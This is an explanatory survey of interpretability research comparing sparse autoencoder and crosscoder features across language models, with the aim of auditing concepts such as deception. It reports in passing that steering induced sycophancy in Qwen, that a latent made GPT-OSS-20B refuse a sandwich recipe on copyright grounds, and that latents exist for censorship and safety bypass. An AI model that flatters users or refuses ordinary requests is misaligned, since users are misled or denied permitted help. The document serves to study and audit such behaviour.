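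The best evidence that latents are real units is the large stable group in GPT-2, which carries most of the information the model uses and mostly disappears when the weights are random. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) also give a theoretical argument in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, based on a theorem about sparse dictionaries. Suppose every activation is a sum of $k$ directions from some dictionary, and no two such combinations produce the same activation. Then any two dictionaries that perfectly reconstruct enough examples, using $k$ directions per example, must be identical except for order and scale. In this view, instability is an engineering problem. On artificial data built from 16 features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. On a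 language model's activations, TopK SAEs with different seeds reached an average of 0.80.

The 0.80 is an average cosine, so it doesn't show what share of latents match. If 60% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other 40% had 0.575, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass the usual cutoff. The theorem guarantees uniqueness for a particular set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of latents. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that is about $10^{363}$ examples. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that most SAEs allow only positive coefficients, so a feature that can take either sign needs two latents pointing in opposite directions. Such pairs are a known barrier to this kind of guarantee.

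Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs of different sizes don't find the same features. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. In the 1,536-latent SAE, 657 latents had no close match in the 768-latent one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE was incomplete.

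Larger dictionaries also contained latents that seemed to combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent SAE, and it split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people and Germany. GPT-4o-mini, given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

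SAEs learn latents for combinations of features because this lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions, each active with strength 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each has a penalty of 2. An SAE with a single "blue square" latent pointing between them achieves the same reconstruction with one coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. With enough latents to cover every combination of colour and shape, the second solution has the lower penalty whatever the seed. A latent can therefore be stable across seeds and still be a product of the training objective, so stability is weaker evidence that latents are real units of the model than it first appears.

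The model could still use a direction as a whole even if it resembles a mixture of "scientist" and "Germany". The second SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions it split, so the rest may well contain something specific to Einstein. To find out, researchers would have to test whether later layers respond differently to the combined direction than to the sum of its parts.

The outside researcher can compare her deception latents before this question is settled, but she should be cautious about drawing conclusions from a missing match. The second model may represent deception through several latents that her search considered only one at a time, or its SAE may have missed the latent because of its random seed. Retraining the SAE with different seeds makes the latter less likely. If a latent appears in half of all runs, five independent runs will all miss it only about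 3% of the time.

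## Released sparse autoencoder suites and how far they match

Training a dictionary several times takes a lot of compute, so many researchers download one that another group has trained. A released suite is a set of SAEs for one model or model family, usually with several dictionaries per layer. Teams that download the same file get the same latents in the same order, which wouldn't happen if they each trained their own SAE on the same model. They can then identify a latent by its number and check or extend each other's findings.

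For example, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports that latent 4327 at layer 40 of Google's Gemma 3 27B, labeled "Olympic athletes", failed to fire on a Serbian sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier when the sentence was in Cyrillic. Anyone can load the same sparse autoencoder and test that sentence and others.

Identifying a latent takes more than its layer and number. At layer 53 of the same model, Google offers residual-stream SAEs in four widths and with three sparsity targets, so there can be a dozen different latents numbered 2878. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* shows one of them. It first attributes its examples to the chat model with 27 billion parameters and later to the one with 270 million, which has fewer than 20 layers. The second attribution must be wrong for a latent at layer 53, but a reader could not have caught the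 same mistake for a latent at layer 12, which both models have.

### Suites from Google, Shanghai and Alibaba

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and for three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. The project used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, an amount few outside groups could afford.

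*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) comes from Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutes, not Meta. The researchers trained 256 sparse networks on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with two widths for each of four sites in each of 32 layers. The networks at three of the sites are SAEs. Those at the fourth are transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input.

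Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers Gemma 3 at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues' *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes SAEs at three sites in every layer, as well as skip-transcoders. The skip-transcoders have a direct linear path from input to output, so their latents only need to capture the rest. The suite also includes models that span several layers. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives a total of over 1 trillion trained parameters.

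Other developers have since published their own suites. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers seven models. Smaller efforts include *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, whose SAEs were trained only on programming text.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base or chat model | Base, plus three layers of the 9B chat model | Base | Both | Base, except one 27B chat model |
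| Sites | Residual stream, attention heads, MLP output | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoder | As Gemma Scope, plus skip-transcoders and multi-layer models | Residual stream |
| Latents per dictionary | 16K to 1M | 32K or 128K | 16K to 1M | 32K to 128K |
| Sparsity rule | JumpReLU | TopK with 50 active, then converted to a threshold | JumpReLU with targets of 10 to 150 active | TopK with 50 or 100 active |
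| Training text | Similar to Gemma 1's pretraining text | SlimPajama, a public collection | Similar to Gemma 3's pretraining text, plus chats | In-house pretraining text |
| Normalization | Fixed scaling factor | Fixed scaling factor | Fixed scaling factor | Extreme activations filtered out |
| Reported quality | Loss increase, variance unexplained | Loss increase, "explained variance" | Loss increase, variance unexplained | No reconstruction scores with the training details |

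### False differences between models

Suppose the outside researcher looks for deception latents in the chat versions of Gemma 3 and Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries for Google's chat models, but Llama Scope's SAEs were trained only on the base model. Llama Scope tested one of these SAEs in both versions of Llama by replacing the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. The paper warns that the smaller rise doesn't show a better fit, because the chat text may have been less sensitive to the errors.

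Lieberum and colleagues also found that base-model SAEs raised a chat model's loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model did, but had worse reconstruction error. They suggest this could be because chat training adds features with little effect on next-token prediction. If a deception feature were among them, Llama would appear to lack it only because its SAEs could not have learned it.

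Even two sets of chat-model SAEs can differ in their training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that the first Gemma Scope's chat SAEs were trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, and they suspected that these SAEs had missed chat-specific features. For Gemma Scope 2, the team fine-tuned the base-model SAEs on responses written by the chat models. Model training can also differ within a single suite. Qwen-Scope's 27B model is its only chat model, so a difference between it and the 9B model could come from size or from chat training.

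The suites also read activations at different sites. Llama Scope's attention SAEs read the output of the whole attention layer, while Google's read the heads' outputs before a final linear step combines them. Qwen-Scope reads only the residual stream, where a concept that layer 5 added may still be present at layer 20. Each of Llama Scope's MLP SAEs covers only what one MLP block adds, so someone who compared them with Qwen-Scope could mistakenly conclude that a concept persists for fifteen layers in Qwen but only one in Llama.

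A gap in an SAE's training text can also be mistaken for a weakness in the model. Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, they think because the training text was mostly English. The Qwen suite, trained only on code, has a similar bias. Its model card reports that the SAEs reconstructed the model's written reasoning better after 50 million tokens of code than after 110 million. Document length also matters. The SAEs that He and colleagues trained on documents of up to 1,024 tokens had 12% higher reconstruction error towards the end of 8,192-token documents, which could affect a study of long conversations.

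Sparsity settings determine how often latents fire. If $L$ of a dictionary's $N$ latents are active on a typical token, the average latent fires on a share $L/N$ of tokens. This share is $50/32{,}768$, or about 0.15%, for Llama Scope's narrow dictionaries, and about 0.004% for a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with 262,144 latents and a target of 10. A deception latent could therefore fire 40 times less often in Gemma 3 than in Llama because of the dictionary settings alone. Google also added a penalty on frequent latents for the second suite, and McDougall and colleagues report that it could eliminate every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. The first Gemma Scope had a cluster of very frequent latents, and readers could easily mistake their disappearance for a change between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

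Normalization affects the size of the coefficients. Typical activation length can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so Google and the Llama Scope team rescaled activations during training, then built the reverse scaling into the released weights. The coefficients are therefore in each model's own units and, like the lengths of steering vectors, can't be compared directly across models. The Qwen team instead filtered out extremely long activations, which occurred most often at the first token in two of its models. Its SAEs weren't trained to reconstruct these, so a script that includes the first token could produce strange results that look like a property of the Qwen models.

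### When one concept becomes several latents

Dictionary width causes the most trouble when counting features because of feature splitting, in which one latent in a narrow dictionary seems to break up into several specialized latents in a wider one. For example, He et al.'s 128K-latent dictionary for layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B had a latent that fired only on Brexit, while the most similar latent in their smaller dictionaries was a general one for historical movements.

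The same could happen to a safety concept. In a made-up case, a dictionary with 16,384 latents has one for deception, while another with 262,144 latents, trained on the same activations, has four, for fraud, bluffing, white lies and hidden motives. The wider dictionary has four times as many deception latents, but they make up a smaller share of its total (0.0015%, compared with 0.0061%), even though both dictionaries describe the same model. A claim that one company's model has 40 "safety features" and another's has 10 would be meaningless if the counts came from dictionaries of different widths. Dividing by width wouldn't fix the problem, since there is no reason to expect every concept to split at the same rate.

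The researcher can at least measure how much width matters. Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs for one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with matched sparsity coefficients and widths that double at each step from about 16,000 to 524,000. If the number of deception latents grew sixfold across those widths, a sixfold gap between two companies' suites would not be surprising.

He and colleagues present the Brexit latent as an entirely new feature, not a combination of features from the smaller dictionaries, but they show only that the most similar latent in those dictionaries was more general. Like the Albert Einstein latent that Leask and colleagues split, the Brexit latent could still be a mixture, perhaps of latents for the United Kingdom, the European Union and leaving.

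Google trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with a Matryoshka loss, which makes the first part of a dictionary reconstruct activations on its own and so favors keeping broad concepts there. The method should also reduce feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing wherever a specific one does. Absorption can spoil an experiment. For example, if a general latent for historical movements never fired on text about Brexit, removing it would have no effect on that text. McDougall and colleagues still list it as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting.

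### Quality scores on different scales

A researcher might hope to allow for all this by checking how good each dictionary is. The two Gemma suites report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), while Llama Scope reports a quantity called explained variance (EV):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2}.$$

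Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. FVU compares the SAE's squared error with the activations' variance around that average, while EV compares it with their average squared length. Suppose the average squared length is 100, of which 80 comes from the average activation and 20 from variation around it, and the SAE's squared error is 4. The SAE then explains 80% of the variance by the first formula and 96% by the second.

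Using one formula for every model would not be enough. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which a few very large activation values put most of the variance along a single direction. Its share in the middle layers ranged from 70% to 99.9%. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, which hides their errors elsewhere. If $w$ is the direction's share of the variance,

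$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{elsewhere}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1-w}.$$

An FVU of 1% would mean an error of about 3% outside the main direction in Gemma 2 9B, where $w$ is 0.70, and about 28% in Pythia-1.4B, where it is 0.964. In the worst case, SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The effect is milder in Gemma Scope 2, where the error outside the main direction is about 2.1 times the total FVU. The effect also depends on which tokens the researcher includes. Leaving out the first position cut the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share in Qwen-2.5-7B stayed at 99.7%.

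Delisle and Tan found that the same direction distorts rankings of latents by importance. When they ranked the latents of GPT-2 SAEs by how much removing each one hurt the model's predictions, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained from another seed. The two Gemma 2 models did not have this problem. If everyone used one released dictionary for GPT-2, they would all agree on the top 50 and might never notice that most of those latents depend on the seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of width and sparsity at selected layers, so outsiders can check for this problem there.

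### Loading dictionaries and looking up labels

SAELens is a Python library that gives researchers a common way to load dictionaries, much as a common access interface does for activations. A researcher names a release and a dictionary, and one call loads it. Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the model card for the 4B chat model's dictionaries, gives the example `layer_12_width_16k_l0_small`. Here L0 is the number of latents active on a token, and "small" means a target of 10 to 20. "Large" means 60 to 150 on the card, but the announcement gives 90 to 150 for its biggest setting, so it is safer to quote the exact value from the configuration file. Even with the right dictionary, the input may be wrong, because TransformerLens may have centred the residual stream.

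Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up latents, along with the texts that activate them and short descriptions of what they seem to represent. Its page *26-GEMMASCOPE-2-TRANSCODER-262K* also gives the path of the exact weights file, which includes a sparsity setting missing from the page's name. The site covers suites from different developers, but its *Qwen Scope* page does not let users run new text through Alibaba's dictionaries.

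Language models write most of these descriptions after reading the examples that activate a latent most strongly, and the wording varies by model. For latent 4327, Claude Sonnet wrote "Olympic athletes" and Gemini Flash Lite wrote "Olympic athletes and comebacks", so a keyword search for "comebacks" would find the latent only in Gemini's labels.

The average quality of a suite's labels can also mislead. Smith and colleagues point out that the usual score counts every latent equally, however often it fires. A dictionary of 1,000 latents would score 99% if 990 had clear labels and 10 made no sense. But if each clear latent fired on 0.1% of tokens and each senseless one on 20%, about one clear latent and two senseless ones would be active on a typical token. They suggest weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

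### Testing labels in two alphabets

A label can fit the examples it was based on and still be wrong for other text. Karne tested this using Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Software can convert one script to the other without loss, so both versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning. He ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which latents in the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, were active on the last token.

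He first measured the overlap between two sentences' active latents as the number they share divided by the number active in either. The average was 0.39 for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. The two Serbian scripts scored 0.73. If each sentence activated 15 latents, these scores would mean about 8, 3 and 13 shared latents. Many latents therefore respond to meaning across languages. The overall pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B with the Llama Scope SAEs.

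To test the labels, Karne picked latents whose labels described a topic and that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. He then checked how often they failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
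| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English and about twice as often as Russian. The first ratio overstates the problem because Karne had selected latents that fired on the English and Russian sentences, which favored those languages. The gap between the two Serbian scripts is stronger evidence because Karne used neither to select the latents. Karne suggests that the latents work best on the kinds of text most common in the model's training data, and Serbian Cyrillic is probably the rarest of the four.

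The model may have understood the sentence even though the latent missed it. A different, perhaps more general, latent may have fired instead, and Karne looked only at the last token. But the miss does mean that two latents labelled "deception" in two companies' models may cover different languages. If one model had been trained on much more Chinese than the other, its latent might fire on Chinese examples that the other's missed, and the labels wouldn't show the difference.

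### Why Google DeepMind released a second suite

Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2 after deciding to put less effort into basic research on SAEs, a decision Smith and colleagues explained in 2025. They had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts with new jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's refusals). A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE latent could fit even the training examples. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

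Other groups had reported similar disappointments, and the team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field. But it had found some uses for them, such as spotting formatting quirks in its own data that could have misled the probes. When Google DeepMind announced the new suite, it said it still hoped the SAEs would "serve as a useful tool for the community". McDougall and colleagues are particularly interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in debugging strange behaviour, and less interested in new SAE designs. Releasing the suite is consistent with the team's doubts, because it saves others from having to train their own SAEs.

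In the probe experiment, Gemma 2 9B's activations clearly contained information about harmful intent, but a probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction did worse on the new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations. The SAE had probably lost some of that information. So if the outside researcher finds no deception latent in the second developer's suite, she should train a probe on the raw activations before concluding that the model doesn't represent deception.

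## Translating features and training one dictionary for several models

An outside researcher who compares two developers' dictionaries has to match latents after the dictionaries are trained, and many latents have no match. She can instead learn a map that converts one model's activations into the other's, or train a single dictionary on several models at once, so that latent 500, for example, is the same latent in all of them. Because both methods are designed to find correspondences, they may produce them even when the models have little in common.

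### A linear map between two models

The simplest version is model stitching, which learns a linear map from one residual stream to another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained a pair of maps between a smaller model A and a larger model B:

$$h_B \approx h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad h_A \approx h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow.$$

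Training minimises the squared error in both directions, plus a penalty if mapping an activation to the other model and back doesn't recover the original. The matrices can rotate and stretch activations, so it doesn't matter that the two models have different widths and arbitrary axes.

To test the maps, Chen and colleagues ran one model up to a middle or later layer, converted its activation, and let the other model finish the computation. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

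| Models | A alone | B alone | A, then B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Every combination did worse than either model alone, although GPT-2 small followed by GPT-2 medium did almost as well as GPT-2 small. A linear map therefore preserves most, but not all, of the information the second model uses.

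The same maps can convert an SAE. To use A's SAE on B, a researcher maps B's activation down to A, applies the SAE and maps the result back up. The extra steps are linear, so the whole procedure amounts to a new SAE for B. In the Gemma pair, the fraction of variance unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42 after the transfer. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the larger model's 3,584-dimensional activations have to pass through the smaller model's 2,304 dimensions. The converted SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, training from it took 30–50% less compute than training from scratch to explain around 90% of the variance.

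Single directions also transferred, with exceptions. Probes transferred from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160M. Steering vectors that made one Gemma model answer in a given language worked well in a second Gemma model for some languages and badly for others, and they tended to work better for common languages. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-2 SAE latents that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those that respond to meaning, such as food or animals, tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. A deception latent would belong to the second group, so a failed transfer would be weak evidence that the other model lacked the feature.

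### Lining up text when tokenizers differ

Each of those pairs came from one model family and shared a tokenizer. When the models come from different companies, the researcher first has to match activations that belong to the same piece of text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) does this by turning tokens back into text. Its algorithm compares the next token from each model. If the two don't match, it adds a token to the side with less text and repeats until the text on both sides is the same.

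Suppose one tokenizer splits "unrelated" into "un" and "related", and the other splits it into "unre" and "lated".

| Step | Model A's window | Model B's window | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | un | unre | Adds a token to A |
| 2 | unrelated | unre | Adds a token to B |
| 3 | unrelated | unrelated | Accepts the match |

It then keeps one activation per model, from the last token in each window ("related" and "lated"). By then, both models have processed the whole word.

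This worked on 992 of 1,000 texts for Llama and Qwen, and most of the failures were chats with unusual characters. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the algorithm to four models. Of about 4 million windows, 93% needed only one token from every model. The few failures came from scripts such as Khmer and Lao, which some tokenizers split in the middle of a character, and from very long strings of digits. The text was English, so a study of other languages could lose much more of its data.

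Lan and colleagues' method for comparing the geometry of matched latents needed a shared tokenizer, and this algorithm removes that restriction. It can't guarantee that the two activations play the same role, because "lated" on its own is a more unusual token than "related", and part of its activation may encode how unusual it is.

### Crosscoders and latents reserved for one model

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of several layers or models at once, with one set of latents for all. For two models, leaving out the biases,

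$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(W_e^A x^A + W_e^B x^B\big)\right), \qquad \hat{x}^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B.$$

Latent $i$ has a single coefficient $f_i$ but a separate direction in each model, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. The lengths of these directions show how much each model's reconstruction depends on the latent. The usual summary is the relative decoder norm:

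$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}.$$

If the lengths are 0.9 in model A and 0.1 in model B, the score is 0.9, and the latent belongs mostly to A. A score near 0.5 means the models share it.

Crosscoders are biased towards shared latents, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces two terms of the loss instead of one. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the 500 most Llama-specific latents had an average score of 0.89, so even these were partly shared with Qwen.

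The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) reserves some latents for each model in advance. Of its 131,072 latents, 6,554 can reconstruct only the first model's activations, another 6,554 only the second's, and the remaining 117,964 can reconstruct both. A reserved latent's direction in the other model is exactly zero.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial data, so they knew which concepts each model had. They built the activations of two simulated models from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which existed in only one model. The DFC recovered more of the 102 than two other crosscoder designs did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also generally gave more false positives, meaning reserved latents that matched a shared concept or no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good trade for a safety audit, because an auditor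 can dismiss false positives but can't investigate a concept that the method missed.

On real models, they trained DFCs on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the middle layers. One compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and the other compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The clearest reserved latents were these:

| Model | Latent | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
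|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda | A franker answer about Tiananmen Square, which the model normally refuses to discuss |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda | Less censorship |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Claims that the United States is superior | Nothing interpretable |
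| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe, on copyright grounds | Attempts at protected text, mostly invented |

The copyright latent is the most encouraging, because the researchers hadn't been looking for it. The others confirmed differences that earlier work had led them to expect. Across five DFCs trained on Llama and Qwen with different seeds or partition sizes, the party-alignment latent appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism latent in four. Narrower latents, such as one for Hong Kong's political status, appeared in some but not others.

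### When a reserved latent isn't really exclusive

A latent in Qwen's partition is exclusive to Qwen by construction, so Jiralerspong and Bricken needed an independent check of exclusivity. They trained a stitching map between the two models and used it to convert the latent's direction. They then steered one model with the original direction and the other with the converted one, and asked Claude to rate how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means the effects had nothing in common. All the political latents they highlighted scored 5, and the DFC's reserved latents generally scored higher than the plain crosscoder's most one-sided latents.

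But a failed conversion gets the same score as a real difference. One Llama latent made Llama write about floating islands. With the converted direction, Qwen repeated phrases like "the user is the user", so the latent got a perfect score of 5. Yet Qwen very likely has some way of representing a floating island. Latents for hiking trails and leap years also scored 5. Stitching lost some latents for meaning even between two sizes of GPT-2, so it will surely lose some between Llama and Qwen.

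A second reason for doubt is that both partitions contained latents for hacking, violence, sexual content and attempts to bypass safety training. Qwen's also had one for manipulation through charm or deception, and Llama's had one for psychological manipulation. The DFC reserves 6,554 latents for each model regardless of how many differences exist, and it seems to have filled some of them with features that both models have. An outside researcher could easily find a "deception" latent in each partition and report one shared feature as two exclusive ones.

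Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most reserved latents don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend using the method for screening, followed by other tests. They also use "exclusive" narrowly. They claim only that Llama has no direction matching Qwen's for Chinese politics, although Llama does know about the subject.

The shared latents have a more direct use. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily) that they had found in Llama without the crosscoder. They picked the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to it and averaged the same latents' Qwen directions:

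$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A).$$

After rescaling, they added the result to Qwen's activations, and Qwen became sycophantic too. The closest single latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with the original direction, so the effect came from the combination of latents. They give sample answers but no success rate. Still, this is a good test because the crosscoder wasn't trained on the sycophancy direction. The outside researcher could try the same with a deception direction from the first developer's model.

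### One dictionary that works on each model alone

A crosscoder computes its coefficients from all its models together, which makes it inconvenient to study just one of them. Two designs from work on images come closer to a reusable dictionary. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced the USAE, in which one model's encoder produces the coefficients and each model's decoder uses them to reconstruct that model's activations. *SPARC* (2025) makes all the models use the same active latents.

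SharedSAE builds on these. Ognev and colleagues trained it on four base models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share a set of 32,768 latents. For each piece of text, SharedSAE adds up the four models' coefficients for each latent and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. All four models then use those latents, each with its own coefficients.

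Simple addition would let one model decide everything, because the typical length of an activation differs by three orders of magnitude among these models. In a trial without any correction, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total. SharedSAE therefore divides each model's coefficients $a_m$ by their overall length before adding them:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right).$$

Suppose two models must share one latent out of three, and their coefficients are (400, 300, 0) and (0, 3, 4). The raw totals are (400, 303, 4), so the first latent is selected even though its coefficient in the second model is 0. After normalization the coefficients are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), the totals are (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), and the second latent is selected. The models then use their original coefficients for it, 300 and 3.

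Model dropout prepares the dictionary for use on a single model. In half of the training steps, one randomly selected model determines which latents are used for all the models. In a smaller trial without dropout, SharedSAE explained only 16% of the variance in Gemma's activations when Gemma alone determined the latents. With dropout, it explained 73%.

Ognev and colleagues compared the full version with the other designs and with a dedicated SAE for each model. The figures are shares of variance explained.

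| Dictionary | Average of four models | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| SharedSAE, each model choosing alone | 0.803 | 0.821 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.787 |
| SPARC, all models choosing | 0.732 | 0.631 |
| SPARC, each model choosing alone | 0.613 | 0.251 |
| Plain crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of what the dedicated SAEs explain. SPARC and the plain crosscoder collapse on Gemma, which has the most extreme activations of the four models. SPARC used only 7,719 latents for Gemma on its own, compared with 31,097 for OLMo.

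Crosscoders can avoid this collapse. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder explained 82% of the variance in Llama and Qwen after they rescaled the activations so that both models contributed equally. The comparison is good evidence that SharedSAE works but weaker evidence that the other methods can't, because SharedSAE's own developers ran it, rewrote USAE from its published description, and applied both designs from the earlier image work to a task they weren't made for.

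SharedSAE's latents also behave more alike across models. When latents are selected separately for each model, a latent's coefficients in two models have a median correlation of 0.785, compared with 0.428 for the best matches between separately trained SAEs. The shared dictionary's correlation is also slightly higher than the 0.77 that Ognev and colleagues got by matching two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds.

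### Is the agreement manufactured?

SharedSAE's training rewards agreement between models. Part of its loss measures how well one model's coefficients reconstruct another model's activations, and joint selection makes all four models use the same latents by definition. High correlations could therefore result more from the training than from similarities between the models.

SPARC's median correlation falls from 0.94 when latents are selected jointly across models to 0.00 when they are selected separately for each model. SharedSAE's falls only from 0.90 to 0.785. On a typical token, separate selection gives all four models the same 59 of their 128 latents, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Joint selection at the time of measurement therefore explains little of SharedSAE's agreement.

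The encoders were still trained with a loss that favours agreement. When Ognev and colleagues removed the cross-model part of the loss in a smaller trial, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the number of a latent's 50 strongest positions that all four models shared fell from 20 to 10. That part of the loss therefore produced much of the agreement, and joint selection during training still contributed to the rest.

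Latents can also be compared by their descriptions, which play no part in the loss. For each of 90 latents, Ognev and colleagues wrote a separate label from each model's strongest examples, and for 88 of them all four labels named the same concept. The labels are not fully independent, because the researchers had picked latents whose coefficients already correlated across models. If four models respond most strongly to the same passages, labels based on those passages will naturally agree. In a broader sample of 100 latents, only 10.6% of the pairings of a shared label with a model met the researchers' standard for clarity. The dedicated SAEs did no better, at 4–10%.

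Steering is more convincing evidence because the loss doesn't measure what later layers do with an activation. Ognev and colleagues steered each model with 12 shared latents. At twice a latent's usual strength, the share of continuations that contained the concept rose by 30 to 42 percentage points, though the text became less coherent. Random latents of the same strength changed that share by at most 4 points. Latents for broad topics such as geology worked in all four models, while those for month names or citation years worked in none. A latent's effects in different models were related but far from identical. Of the 30 tokens that a latent promoted most in one model, a median of 19% were also in the other model's top 30, compared with none for mismatched latents. The 19% underestimates the similarity, since the geology latent promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents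 in Qwen.

Ognev and colleagues also tested the dictionary on models that had no influence on it. They trained SharedSAE on three of the models, froze the latents, and trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. On average, the shared dictionary explained 98% as much of the fourth model's variance as its dedicated SAE did, and the fourth model's correlations were as high as those of models trained together. The frozen four-model dictionary also worked for a chat version of Llama, a model from Tencent, and a version of Qwen that mostly uses a different kind of attention. The dictionary is therefore not specific to the models that trained it. But the added model's encoder is trained to match the latents that the original models select, so its agreement with them doesn't arise independently either.

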